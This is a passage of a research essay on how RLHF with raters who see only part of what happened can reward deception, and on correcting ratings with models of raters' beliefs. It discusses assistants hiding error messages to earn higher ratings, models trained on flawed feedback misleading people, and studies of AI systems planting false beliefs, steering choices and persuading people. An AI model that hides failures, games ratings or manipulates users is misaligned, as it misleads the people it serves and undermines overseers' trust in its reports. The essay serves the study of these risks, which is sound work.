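The argument depends on the rater having a blind spot. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that when people see everything and choose according to Boltzmann's formula, enough comparisons determine the true return up to an added constant. The highest-rated policy is then also the best one. A user who could see that the assistant was discarding error messages would value a hidden failure at −6 and a visible one at −5, so the assistant would no longer gain by hiding failures.

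Developers can move closer to this by showing raters more, such as the commands an assistant ran, or by collecting ratings after people have used the result. But raters can have access to information without taking it in. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could see the whole passage and run every program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes. Assistants that work for hours give people far more than that to check.

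Raters can't always solve the problem by being stricter either. An abstract example from Lang and colleagues applies to the Python user. Suppose the assistant can either attempt a proper repair, which works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves an error message, or make the program skip the package, which always removes the message. The user sees only whether there is a message. If the user rates a clean screen higher, the assistant learns to skip the package, because that produces a clean screen every time. If the user rates an error message higher, the assistant learns to leave errors in place. No way of rating these two screens would lead the assistant to choose the proper repair.

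### Raters who know the policy

The argument also fails if the rater knows how the assistant behaves. If the rater knows that this assistant always hides its failures, a silent log after an attempted installation can only mean failure, so the rater scores it −6. The rater's average estimate for the hiding policy is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, which is its true value and less than the 2.5 for reporting errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, J_obs equals J if the rater knows the exact policy, understands how actions lead to results and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. The rater may still misjudge individual cases, but the errors cancel out on average.

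They call these conditions unrealistic, and training makes them harder to meet because it keeps changing the policy. Ratings of one version of an assistant may reward the next version for a trick that raters haven't seen yet.

General suspicion is easier to achieve than exact knowledge, and it can help. In the CUDA example, news reports about assistants that hide errors might raise p from 0.5 to 0.9, and training would then no longer favor hiding them. But suspicion also penalizes assistants that had a good reason to do nothing, which is why the 90% suspicious rater encouraged a pointless installation. Suspicion may fade too, because raters would have reason to relax if hiding became rare. Once p fell below 5/6, training would favor hiding again.

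Trusting the assistant can also lead a rater to reward the wrong behavior. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the assistant may install NumPy, a Python package whose successful installation leaves nothing in the log. Suppose the package is worth 5 and a failed attempt is worth −1. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 4.5. An assistant that never tries always gets 4.5, while one that tries and succeeds half the time averages 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.75. Training therefore teaches the assistant not to attempt the installation.

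Since raters can't know the policy exactly, developers might instead correct the ratings using a model of what raters believed when they gave them.

### Whether honest behavior generalizes

Many machine learning researchers expect a capable model trained on good examples to keep answering honestly where people can't check. Always being honest seems simpler than being honest except where people would be fooled. Language models also start out with a lot of knowledge about what an honest report looks like, and training mostly rewards real help.

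The experiments partly support this view. Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less when the reward was accurate, so whether training makes models deceptive depends at least partly on what it rewards. But that reward was accurate even on the examples people would have misjudged, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from accurate ratings on easy tasks alone.

However, Williams and colleagues started with a model that, because of its safety training, almost always behaved well in three of their four settings. A few rounds of training on flawed ratings that favored deception were enough to make it behave harmfully. The harmful behavior also spread to related situations that were not part of the training, and often to quite different ones.

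The optimistic view is more plausible when mistaken ratings are rare and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is strong. With λ at 2, the assistant in the first example still reported 97% of its errors. But the penalty also limits how much the assistant can learn from correct ratings. To test the view directly, researchers could train a model only on tasks that people can check, then measure its honesty on tasks where the researchers know the truth and the raters don't.

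## Correcting feedback with a model of the evaluator's beliefs

In an early RLHF experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes praised the hand when it was only between the camera and the ball, because this looked like a grasp. Standard RLHF treats such praise as a judgment of what the hand did, so it teaches the hand to block the camera's view of the ball.

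*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests treating the praise as a response to what the rater believed had happened. If the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, the praise is evidence that they value grasping, but not that they value a hand hovering in front of a ball, because they didn't know they were seeing that. The system interprets the rating by asking what the rater believed, just as interpreting "reinstall the package" required asking what the user thought was wrong.

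### Working backward from ratings to values

To do this with numbers, the system needs a belief matrix B. Each row represents a view the rater might see, and each column represents an event that might have happened. Each entry is the probability the rater gives to that column's event after seeing that row's view. In this invented example, the camera is in front of the robot.

| What the rater sees | Ball grasped | Hand in front of ball | Hand beside ball |
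|---|---|---|---|
| Hand covers the ball | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hand is next to the ball | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a grasp is worth 10 to the rater and the other two outcomes are worth 0. The rater then values the first view at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and the second at 0. The system knows the matrix and these two ratings, and it has to work out what each outcome is worth. If g is the value of a grasp and f the value of a hand in front of the ball, the first view gives

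0.9g + 0.1f = 9

This equation has the right answer, g = 10 and f = 0, as a solution, but also g = 0 and f = 90. A robot trained on the second pair of values would not try to grasp the ball. Thousands more ratings of the same two views wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the 9 and the 0.

A second camera can help even if its picture is poor. Suppose that in a blurry side view, the rater gives a probability of 0.3 to a grasp and 0.7 to a hand in front of the ball. The rater values this view at 3, which adds a second equation:

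0.3g + 0.7f = 3

Now only the values g = 10 and f = 0 fit. The rater is unsure in both views and may be wrong in either, but the system can still recover these values because the two views lead the rater to different beliefs.

Lang and colleagues, who showed that standard RLHF can lead to deceptive inflation, also prove the general rule. Suppose the system knows B and has unlimited comparisons from a rater who follows Boltzmann's formula. A return function G̃ then fits all the comparisons exactly when

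G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

G is the true return function, and c is a constant. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves all the rater's estimates the same. With only the front camera, adding 1 to g and subtracting 9 from f is such a change, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. The matrix Γ adds up the rewards of the states in a history, so its image, im Γ, contains only the returns that some set of state rewards could produce. The ambiguity is the overlap of ker B and im Γ. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true returns up to a constant. This works even if the rater's beliefs are unreasonable, as long as the system has an accurate model of them.

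The restriction to im Γ can remove an ambiguity that the belief matrix leaves open. In the NumPy example, the log can be silent either because the assistant installed the package or because it never tried. With the matrix alone, a system could raise the return of one history and lower the return of the other without changing any rating. But no change to the state rewards would alter only those two returns, so the restriction removes the ambiguity in this case.

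The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values each at 10. The ratings are equally consistent with a value of 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. A system that adopted those values would suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

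### Four small tests

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four cases where standard RLHF learns the wrong policy, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. The previous section described three of these cases. In the fourth, the assistant can install NumPy with an option that writes a long log, which the user would rather not read. A rater who takes silence to mean that the assistant probably didn't try gives the long log a better rating, because the log proves that the installation worked.

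| Case | Best policy | Standard RLHF | With the rater's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success; rater 50% sure that silence hides a failure | Try, and report errors | Tries, and hides errors | Tries, and hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success; rater 90% sure that silence hides a failure | Don't try | Tries, and reports errors | Doesn't try |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success; rater 90% sure that silence means success | Try, with the normal log | Doesn't try | Tries, with the normal log |
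| NumPy, 50% chance of success; rater 10% sure that silence means success | Try, with the normal log | Tries, with the long log | Tries, with the normal log |

Modeling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first case because of the remaining ambiguity. The second case also has some ambiguity, so Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The two NumPy results are better evidence for the method because the theory predicts them.

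The correction succeeds in the second CUDA case, where the assistant leaves CUDA alone even though the rater undervalues that choice by 5.4 points.

The correction can also backfire. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. As long as any ambiguity remains, developers have to choose among the possible values or have the system act cautiously.

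### When the belief model is slightly wrong

In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns, under three conditions. The true matrix must leave no ambiguity. The error must be small enough, and how small depends on the matrix. The system must also choose the returns whose predicted ratings come closest to the real ones. Then

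‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

The bars denote the size of a set of numbers, ρ is a limit on the error in the matrix, and Q is a number that depends only on the true matrix. The same result limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one.

However, Q can be large. In the robot example, the rater gives a grasp a probability of 0.9 in the front view and 0.3 in the side view. If the system assumes 0.84 and 0.36 instead, it infers that a grasp is worth 11 and a hand in front of the ball is worth −1.5, which is close enough for the robot to still learn to grasp. But suppose the side view is almost the same as the front view, so that the rater gives a grasp a probability of 0.8 there and values the view at 8. If the system assumes 0.84 and 0.86, errors of the same size as before, it infers that a grasp is worth 1 and a hand in front of the ball is worth 51. When the views are this similar,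 an error of six percentage points is too large for the theorem to apply.

Developers also need a way to estimate the matrix. They can't infer it from ratings alone, because a rating reflects both how much the rater values an outcome and how likely the rater thinks it is, just as the walk to the closed shop reflected both a desire and a belief. Developers could ask raters what they think happened, but their answers will differ. For a task with thousands of steps, no rater has a probability in mind for every possible history.

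### Features in place of whole histories

Lang and Forré think it more realistic that people judge behavior by a limited number of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Each feature has a reward R. The true value of a history h depends on the features it actually has, while the rating of an observation o depends on the features the rater believes are there:

G(h) = Σ λ(h, feature) · R(feature)

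Rating(o) = Σ ε(o, feature) · R(feature)

Here λ is how strongly the feature is actually present, and ε is how strongly the rater believes it is present. The system uses ε to find the rewards that explain the ratings, then uses λ to calculate true values.

One of their examples concerns security flaws in code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that valid code is worth 2 and a security flaw is worth −5. A rater who doesn't notice a subtle flaw in a valid program gives the program a 2. If the rater never notices any flaws, the ratings contain no information about them, and a system could just as well infer that flaws are worth 100.

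If the rater also scores a program with an obvious flaw, the rater notices the flaw and gives the program 2 − 5 = −3, which shows that flaws are worth −5. A system that can detect the subtle flaw can then lower the first program's score from 2 to −3, so the rater's blind spot no longer affects what the system learns.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the true values. They prove that a model is complete if the actual features of every possible history are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater sometimes believes are present. In practice, raters have to notice every kind of problem at least some of the time, because this method would not detect a harm that nobody ever notices. For example, some users eventually discover that the assistant made their program skip a package, and their complaints could correct the ratings of users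 who never find out.

Prior knowledge can make up for some missing information. In another example, a system learns which stories a child, Alice, likes based on four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of four suitable stories are enough to determine how much she likes or dislikes each feature. Three are enough if the system already assumes that she likes scariness exactly as much as she dislikes moral lessons. If that assumption is wrong, the system will infer the wrong values without any sign of a problem.

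### Using a model that covers the rater's

Developers don't have a list of the features a rater uses, but Lang and Forré show that developers may not need one. A belief model covers the rater's model if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the rater's model can produce. If the covering model is also complete, any rewards in it that explain the ratings will give the correct values.

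They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button in a grid of four squares. The rater sees the grid from below, so they can't tell whether the hand is in the upper or lower row. The rater cares only about where the hand is relative to the button, not about the orientation of the scene. The developer's model lists every arrangement separately but assumes that rotated and mirrored arrangements have the same reward. This model covers the rater's model and is complete. Without that assumption, the ambiguity returns, because pressing could be worth 1 in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image, and the rater would never see the difference. A covering model can leave out the rater's exact features, but it always has at least as much ambiguity as the rater's own model.

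For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose to use the internal activity of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Research on sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into directions that people can interpret, suggests that many human concepts correspond to such directions. The theory needs a linear translation from the model's activity to the rater's features and beliefs to exist, but nobody has to write it down. The procedure has four steps:

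1. Give the model only what the rater saw, and record its internal activity.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the rater's scores from that activity.
3. Give the model the full record of what happened, and apply the same probe.
4. Train the assistant on the resulting scores.

In the CUDA example, the probe would learn from ordinary logs that failed installations get low scores. The model would then read a full record that includes the suppressed error. If the model's activity represents a failed installation the same way in both cases, the probe will give the hidden failure a low score too. In standard RLHF, the reward model may instead read the full record while learning to predict the ratings of people who saw only the log, which is how it comes to favor hidden errors.

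This works only if the rater's mistakes come from missing information. If they can see the code but don't understand it, a capable model will notice flaws they missed, and its internal activity will no longer match their beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. Both ideas are speculative. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally, and a weaker model won't necessarily miss the same flaws as a person.

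Lang and Forré ran no experiments on their theoretical proposal, and they recommend starting with simulated raters whose features and beliefs researchers know. Their main results assume that raters give exact scores. If raters only compare pairs of outputs, as they usually do in RLHF, the proof does not cover the foundation-model version, and only experiments can show how much this matters.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

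Ratings can depend on what the rater believes the system is capable of, as well as on what the rater believes happened. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for one that sometimes swerves.

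In their experiment, people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one video in each pair showed a faster drive that left less room for error. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Each group in the final analysis had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015).

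The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The researchers also excluded 113 of the original 259 participants in quality checks, and they counted only answers people gave with extreme confidence. Still, the result is plausible, and it matters for any attempt to correct ratings. A system with exact information about what raters saw in each video, but none about what they thought of the car's abilities, could misinterpret their worry about crashes as a general preference for slow driving. It might then keep driving slowly after the car had become much safer.

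Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally judge each action by what the system will be able to do after training. They prove that if a rater's estimate of an action's long-term value differs from the ideal estimate by at most δ, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and δ is 2, the loss is at most 20. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without random errors and that the trained policy follows every preference.

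They also trained a simulated agent to cross a grid with cliffs while some of its moves were random. At three of the four levels of randomness, the agent did best when the simulated rater assumed the correct level. When half the moves were random and the rater assumed none were, the agent learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off.

They advise telling raters about the system's known limits and showing them examples of its current behavior. This is much easier than modeling each rater's beliefs. But the experiment also shows that whoever chooses those examples can influence the ratings.

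### When people have no concept for what the system knows

A user who asks for a reinstallation may never have heard of environments. They believe the package is missing, which is false of the computer as a whole but true of the environment their program is using. Because they don't make that distinction, neither fact is quite what they had in mind. This hardly matters in the Python example, because both the user and the assistant understand what it means for the program to run, but it would matter a great deal if what the user wanted had no clear counterpart in the assistant's model of the world.

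*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that human values in general have this difficulty. People care about latent variables, such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear instead of observing directly. They care about how these things really are, not just how they seem. For example, someone can want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out.

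People may care about things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If a system uses this person's inaccurate model of the world, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own, more accurate model, that model contains no ghosts to make happy. A belief matrix has the same problem, because its columns list what might have happened according to the system's model and so include none for a belief about ghosts.

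Even when a translation exists, training may not produce it. Christiano imagines a system that keeps track of bacteria, while the people it works for have only the concept of being sick. To tell them whether Alice is sick, the system could translate from bacteria to sickness, or it could predict what a video of Alice would look like and work out what people would conclude from it. The second method fails when the video is misleading, but it may be simpler to learn because it requires only the system's model of the world and the people's, not a translation between them.

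Correcting the ratings requires both ε, what raters believe, and λ, the actual features described in terms people care about. The indirect method amounts to a human simulator, so it can estimate ε but has no separate way to calculate λ.

Christiano is tentatively optimistic about the problem of missing concepts. He suggests that things we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we do understand. People who know nothing about bacteria can still object to Alice's coughing. This makes the task easier, but the system still has to predict those consequences, sometimes decades ahead, and report them honestly. Focusing on consequences also doesn't help if someone has tampered with the evidence people use to judge them.

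There is also reason to think that many human concepts will have counterparts in a system's model. Wentworth points out that examining one tree tells you something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognize the pattern. Lang and Forré's proposal relies on a similar hope. But a system would have to recognize when a concept has no counterpart, because if it silently substituted the nearest match, it could pursue something nobody wanted.

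People sometimes find that their concepts are mistaken. Someone who stops believing in ghosts, for example, may decide that what really mattered was honoring the dead. A system could try to handle such cases the way the person would want on reflection. This would respect the person's judgment, but the system would have to infer how they would revise their values, which their behavior alone doesn't reveal.

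Developers could also rely less on belief models. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings from people who see little with a few expensive ones from people who see everything. This helps only if somebody can understand the full record. They also suggest letting raters question the system about things they can't see, but the system would have to answer honestly in concepts the raters understand, which requires the same translation.

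## What a system needs to know about people to mislead them

Belief models also create a risk of deception, because a system that models a user's mistaken beliefs can predict which false reports the user will accept. A model of the Python user might include that they judge the program by its error message and have never heard of environments. An assistant could use this to explain environments, or to predict that the user won't notice if the program silently skips the package.

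In an invented example, a repair has failed and the assistant is trying to get the highest rating. Users rate an honest report 0.6. If the assistant hides the failure, users who notice rate it 0 and the rest rate it 1. When half of the users would notice, hiding the failure earns 0.5 on average, so an assistant that can't tell users apart does better by being honest with everyone, which protects the users who wouldn't notice. An assistant that models each user's beliefs can hide the failure from those users and be honest with the others, which raises its average rating to 0.8.

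But if 70% of users would miss the failure, hiding it from everyone earns 0.7, and the assistant without a belief model hides it too.

### The case for avoiding models of people

In 2019, the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for studying AI systems that don't model people at all more closely. A system that has learned very little about people is far from being able to manipulate them. It is unlikely, for example, to trick anyone into launching nuclear weapons.

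Garrabrant later put more weight on a different reason, concerning oversight. Suppose developers can partly see what a system is modeling. They might learn to distinguish modeling physics from modeling people, and could then forbid all modeling of people. But if the system's job requires it to model people, the developers have to distinguish modeling someone to help them from modeling someone to manipulate them, and Garrabrant has little hope that they could.

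Rohin Shah, who led the study of learned biases in simulated planners, agrees that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people. He still thinks that avoiding such models is much less likely to work, because many useful tasks involve people and because learning to reason from human examples seems far easier than discovering general reasoning from scratch. He adds that if people give a system feedback on how it reasons, the system will learn about those people, so a developer who rules out human models gives up much of this oversight.

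Shah thinks a system's task usually affects how much it learns about people more than the source of its feedback does. He suggests, using made-up numbers, that feedback on reasoning might increase what a physics system learns about people tenfold, but add only 1% for a sales system. He would therefore like developers to favor tasks such as physics and engineering over sales and marketing. He also doubts that ignorance of people would keep a vastly more capable system safe, since it could learn about them quickly once it had a reason to.

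Garrabrant doesn't claim that his approach will probably succeed. He thinks the two approaches have different risks and that researchers have neglected his.

Shah's point about tasks seems decisive for an assistant that follows instructions, because interpreting a request means modeling the person who made it. Developers can still limit how much the assistant models about that person. For example, it can find the second environment by inspecting the computer, without knowing anything about the user. Leaving out the user's beliefs would protect users only if a system needs to model beliefs to mislead people.

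### Planting beliefs by arranging what people see

A system can use a model of a person's beliefs to deceive them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual false-belief test, which asks a language model what a character believes. They gave the model a belief and asked it to make the character hold it.

The characters did nothing except watch, and the model could not talk to them. It could only send them in and out of rooms, move objects, and change an object's state, such as the temperature of a minibar. For example, to make Sally believe that a marble is in the basket when it is in the box, the model could let her see it in the basket, send her out, and then move it to the box.

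The 600 tasks consisted of 120 goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Some goals combined two or three beliefs, and some involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs. After passing two simple tasks, 40 people each tried 15 of the 600 in a click-and-drag version.

GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks. It was the only one of the six models to outperform people, though its results varied more between settings than people's did. On the tasks that required a false belief, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in the middle, and two older Claude Haiku models did worst.

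People and models were both worse at planting false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs as for true ones. At that ratio, a model that succeeded 80% of the time with true beliefs would succeed about 40% of the time with false ones. To give someone a true belief, the model only has to let them see the right thing, but to give them a false one, it also has to stop them from seeing what changed.

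Slater and colleagues call this difference a positive signal for alignment. That seems too optimistic. The models were following instructions, so the test measured their ability to deceive and not their willingness. The difficulty may also shrink as models improve. On false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse when it had to act than when it only answered questions about equivalent stories. GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

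An assistant that tracks what the Python user has seen could use that knowledge to make sure they notice which environment is active, or to deceive them by clearing an error from the screen before they look. Real users would be harder to fool than these characters, who could not become suspicious, ask questions or check anything for themselves.

### Steering people with a predictor of their choices

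A system can exploit people without being designed to represent their beliefs. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in ordinary versions of three games. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, against this simulated player, and tested the adversary on new people.

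| Game | People used to train the predictor | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time |
| Press a key for most shapes, but not for a rare one | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 and 155 | The adversary earned more or balanced the earnings, depending on its objective |

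In the first game, players earned a cent for each smiley face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 smileys to each square, so it couldn't give one square more than the other. But players saw only the result for the square they chose. The adversary put smileys on the target square when a player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's smileys when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some players tended to go back to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary put a smiley on the other square just as they left it.

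This required only the probability of the player's next choice, but the prediction had to fit people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got simulated human players to choose the target 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for an adversary trained against the simulated players.

The result is better evidence that the adversary could steer players than that it could exploit them, because the players may not have lost anything. Someone who chose squares at random would expect 25 smileys however the adversary placed them, and a player who mostly chose the target may have received about as many.

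In the second game, the adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how the current player was responding. It still increased errors modestly by putting more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake.

The investment game comes closest to exploitation as defined here. In each of ten rounds, the player receives 20 units and decides how many to invest. The experimenter triples the investment and gives it to a partner, who can return any part of it. One adversary, playing the partner, learned to maximize its own earnings. It encouraged people to invest more by returning a lot at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A player who had known this plan would probably have kept more of the money.

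The predictor may have represented beliefs anyway, since its internal state summarized each player's history and might have included something like the player's expectation that a square would give a reward. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analyzed adversaries of this kind using a network with only four internal units. A measure of players' tendencies before any manipulation correlated at −0.60 with their later susceptibility. The 36% who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options.

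Even if some of those units work like beliefs, the developers only had to train on choices to produce them, so a rule against explicit belief models would not have protected the players. The same kind of predictor can also help protect people. George and colleagues propose fitting one to each user's behavior and looking for unusual changes, which may show that a company is using rewards to steer that user.

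### Persuading people without asking what they know

A system that can talk to people can also influence them in other ways. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to test whether persuaders use what the other player knows and wants. The other player, called the target, chooses one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust in language models, so there are nine effects to know about. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four.

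Two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's preferred proposal, but revealing all of them would lead the target to choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to work out which facts to reveal. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" version, but has to ask or infer it in the "hidden" version.

The target in this study was a bot that always chose the best proposal given its information. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. When the target's beliefs and values were hidden, the 124 human participants succeeded in 29% of games, while OpenAI's o1-preview did not do significantly better than chance (10%). When they were revealed, o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. The model was good at using beliefs and values it was shown, but not at finding them out.

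In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, o3, and then replaced the target bot with people. In one experiment these people followed values the researchers had assigned, and in another they followed their own.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
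| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

With human targets, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders only in the revealed version. In the hidden version, o3 still succeeded about half the time, whereas a persuader revealing facts at random to the bot would succeed at most 7.5% of the time.

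In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions about what the target knew or valued and revealed 4.4 facts, while human persuaders revealed 1.9. The facts o3 revealed would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of these games, so its success with people did not depend on finding the right two facts. Moore and colleagues suggest that it relied on rhetoric and familiar arguments. In one conversation, for example, it seemed to try to change the target's values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

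This is good evidence that persuasion can work without careful belief modeling, but it has limits. People volunteered information that the bot would not have, so o3 may have learned something about them without asking. The researchers also excluded many games because the target's first choice didn't match the target's values, so the 94% figure is based on only 18 games. And o3 dates from April 2025, so the 6% figure may not hold for current models.

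Persuasion can also succeed without exploiting the target. When targets had assigned values, they almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made with the same information, and in 19% of games they made a better one. Some games included a proposal that suited both players better than the target's first choice, so the target could gain by being persuaded.

The results with the bot show that knowing a target's beliefs matters most when the target ignores rhetoric, as the bot did. Showing o3 what the bot knew and valued raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%. A careful person who checks every claim against their own interests would resemble the bot more than most of the human targets did. To mislead someone like that, a system would need to know which facts they are missing.

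### Tailoring arguments or training on success

Large persuasion experiments allow a rough comparison between adapting to a person and learning what persuades people in general. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to language models about political issues. They personalized the models' arguments in several ways, some using the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and others adding details such as age and party. On average, personalization increased the change in people's opinions by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

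They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's stated opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This added 2.32 points for two open Llama models, more than five times the gain from personalization. But it added only 0.63 points for the most advanced models at the time, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

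Training on success therefore had a clear advantage only with the open models. The comparison also doesn't test belief modeling directly, because a system can't tell from someone's age, party and opinion on immigration which mistaken belief the opinion is based on. A system that identified that belief might gain much more than 0.43 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why general methods work so well. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

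The people they were persuading could hardly tell when claims were false. Their sense that the other side had made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims. A system can benefit from a weakness this common without knowing anything about the individual.

### What a system represents and what it pursues

These experiments involve two separate design choices: whether a system represents people's behavior or their beliefs, and whether it pursues approval or what the person wants in the actual situation. Some of the systems pursued another score, such as money or a change of opinion. Such scores belong with approval because a system can also raise them in ways that leave the person worse off.

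| | Pursues approval or another score of its own | Pursues the person's goal in the actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Represents behavior | Standard RLHF; the investment adversary that maximized its own earnings; the reward model for persuasion | Wen and colleagues' models when the reward was true correctness; roughly, the investment adversary that balanced earnings |
| Represents beliefs | A human simulator that repeats what the vault's owners would wrongly conclude; an assistant that hides failures only from users who won't notice | The Lunar Lander assistance; MindClaw; an assistant that tells the Python user about the second environment |

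A system's row is less certain than its column. A language model trained only on ratings may come to represent what raters believe, which would move it from the top row to the bottom one without anyone intending it. GPT-5 in the belief-planting test has no fixed place in the table, because it pursued whatever belief the researchers assigned.

The investment game is the clearest test of how a system's objective affects its behavior. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary that was rewarded for making the two players' total earnings equal. If someone invested 10 of their 20 units, this adversary returned about 10 of the resulting 30, so both players ended with about 20. The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with the adversary that maximized its own earnings. Both adversaries were trained against the same predictor, so the difference came from their objectives. In Wen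 and colleagues' control experiment, models rewarded for true correctness misled people less, which also suggests that the objective matters.

Changing what a system represents without changing its objective had less consistent effects. Personal details added less than half a point to political persuasion, but o3 was about ten times as successful when it could see the bot's knowledge and values. In the invented rating example, where half of the users were likely to notice a failure, adding a belief model to the assistant raised the share of users it misled from zero to half. Rewarding the assistant only when the program really worked would have removed the benefit of hiding the failure, with or without the belief model.

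Whether a system exploits people at all therefore seems to depend more on what it pursues than on what it represents about them. Those representations affect how well it can exploit people who are careful or who differ in what they would notice. No experiment here varied both the system's goal and its representations with the same people and task, so the evidence doesn't show the relative sizes of the two effects.

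The choices also aren't fully independent, because a system can pursue a person's goal only if it identifies that goal correctly. Earnings in a game are easy to count, and tests can often show whether a program works. In such cases, developers can reward the right result without modeling anyone's beliefs. But when the system has to infer the goal from a mistaken person's request, leaving out beliefs can lead it to the wrong goal, as it did when the goal-only model concluded that the Python user probably wanted a fresh install.

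Garrabrant's worry about oversight applies to the whole bottom row. An assistant that explains environments to the Python user could have the same model of the user's beliefs as one that hides a failure from the user. Further training on users' ratings might turn the helpful assistant into the deceptive one without changing that model. A developer who looked inside the assistant and found an accurate record of the user's mistaken beliefs would not know whether the assistant would use it to help the user or to mislead them.
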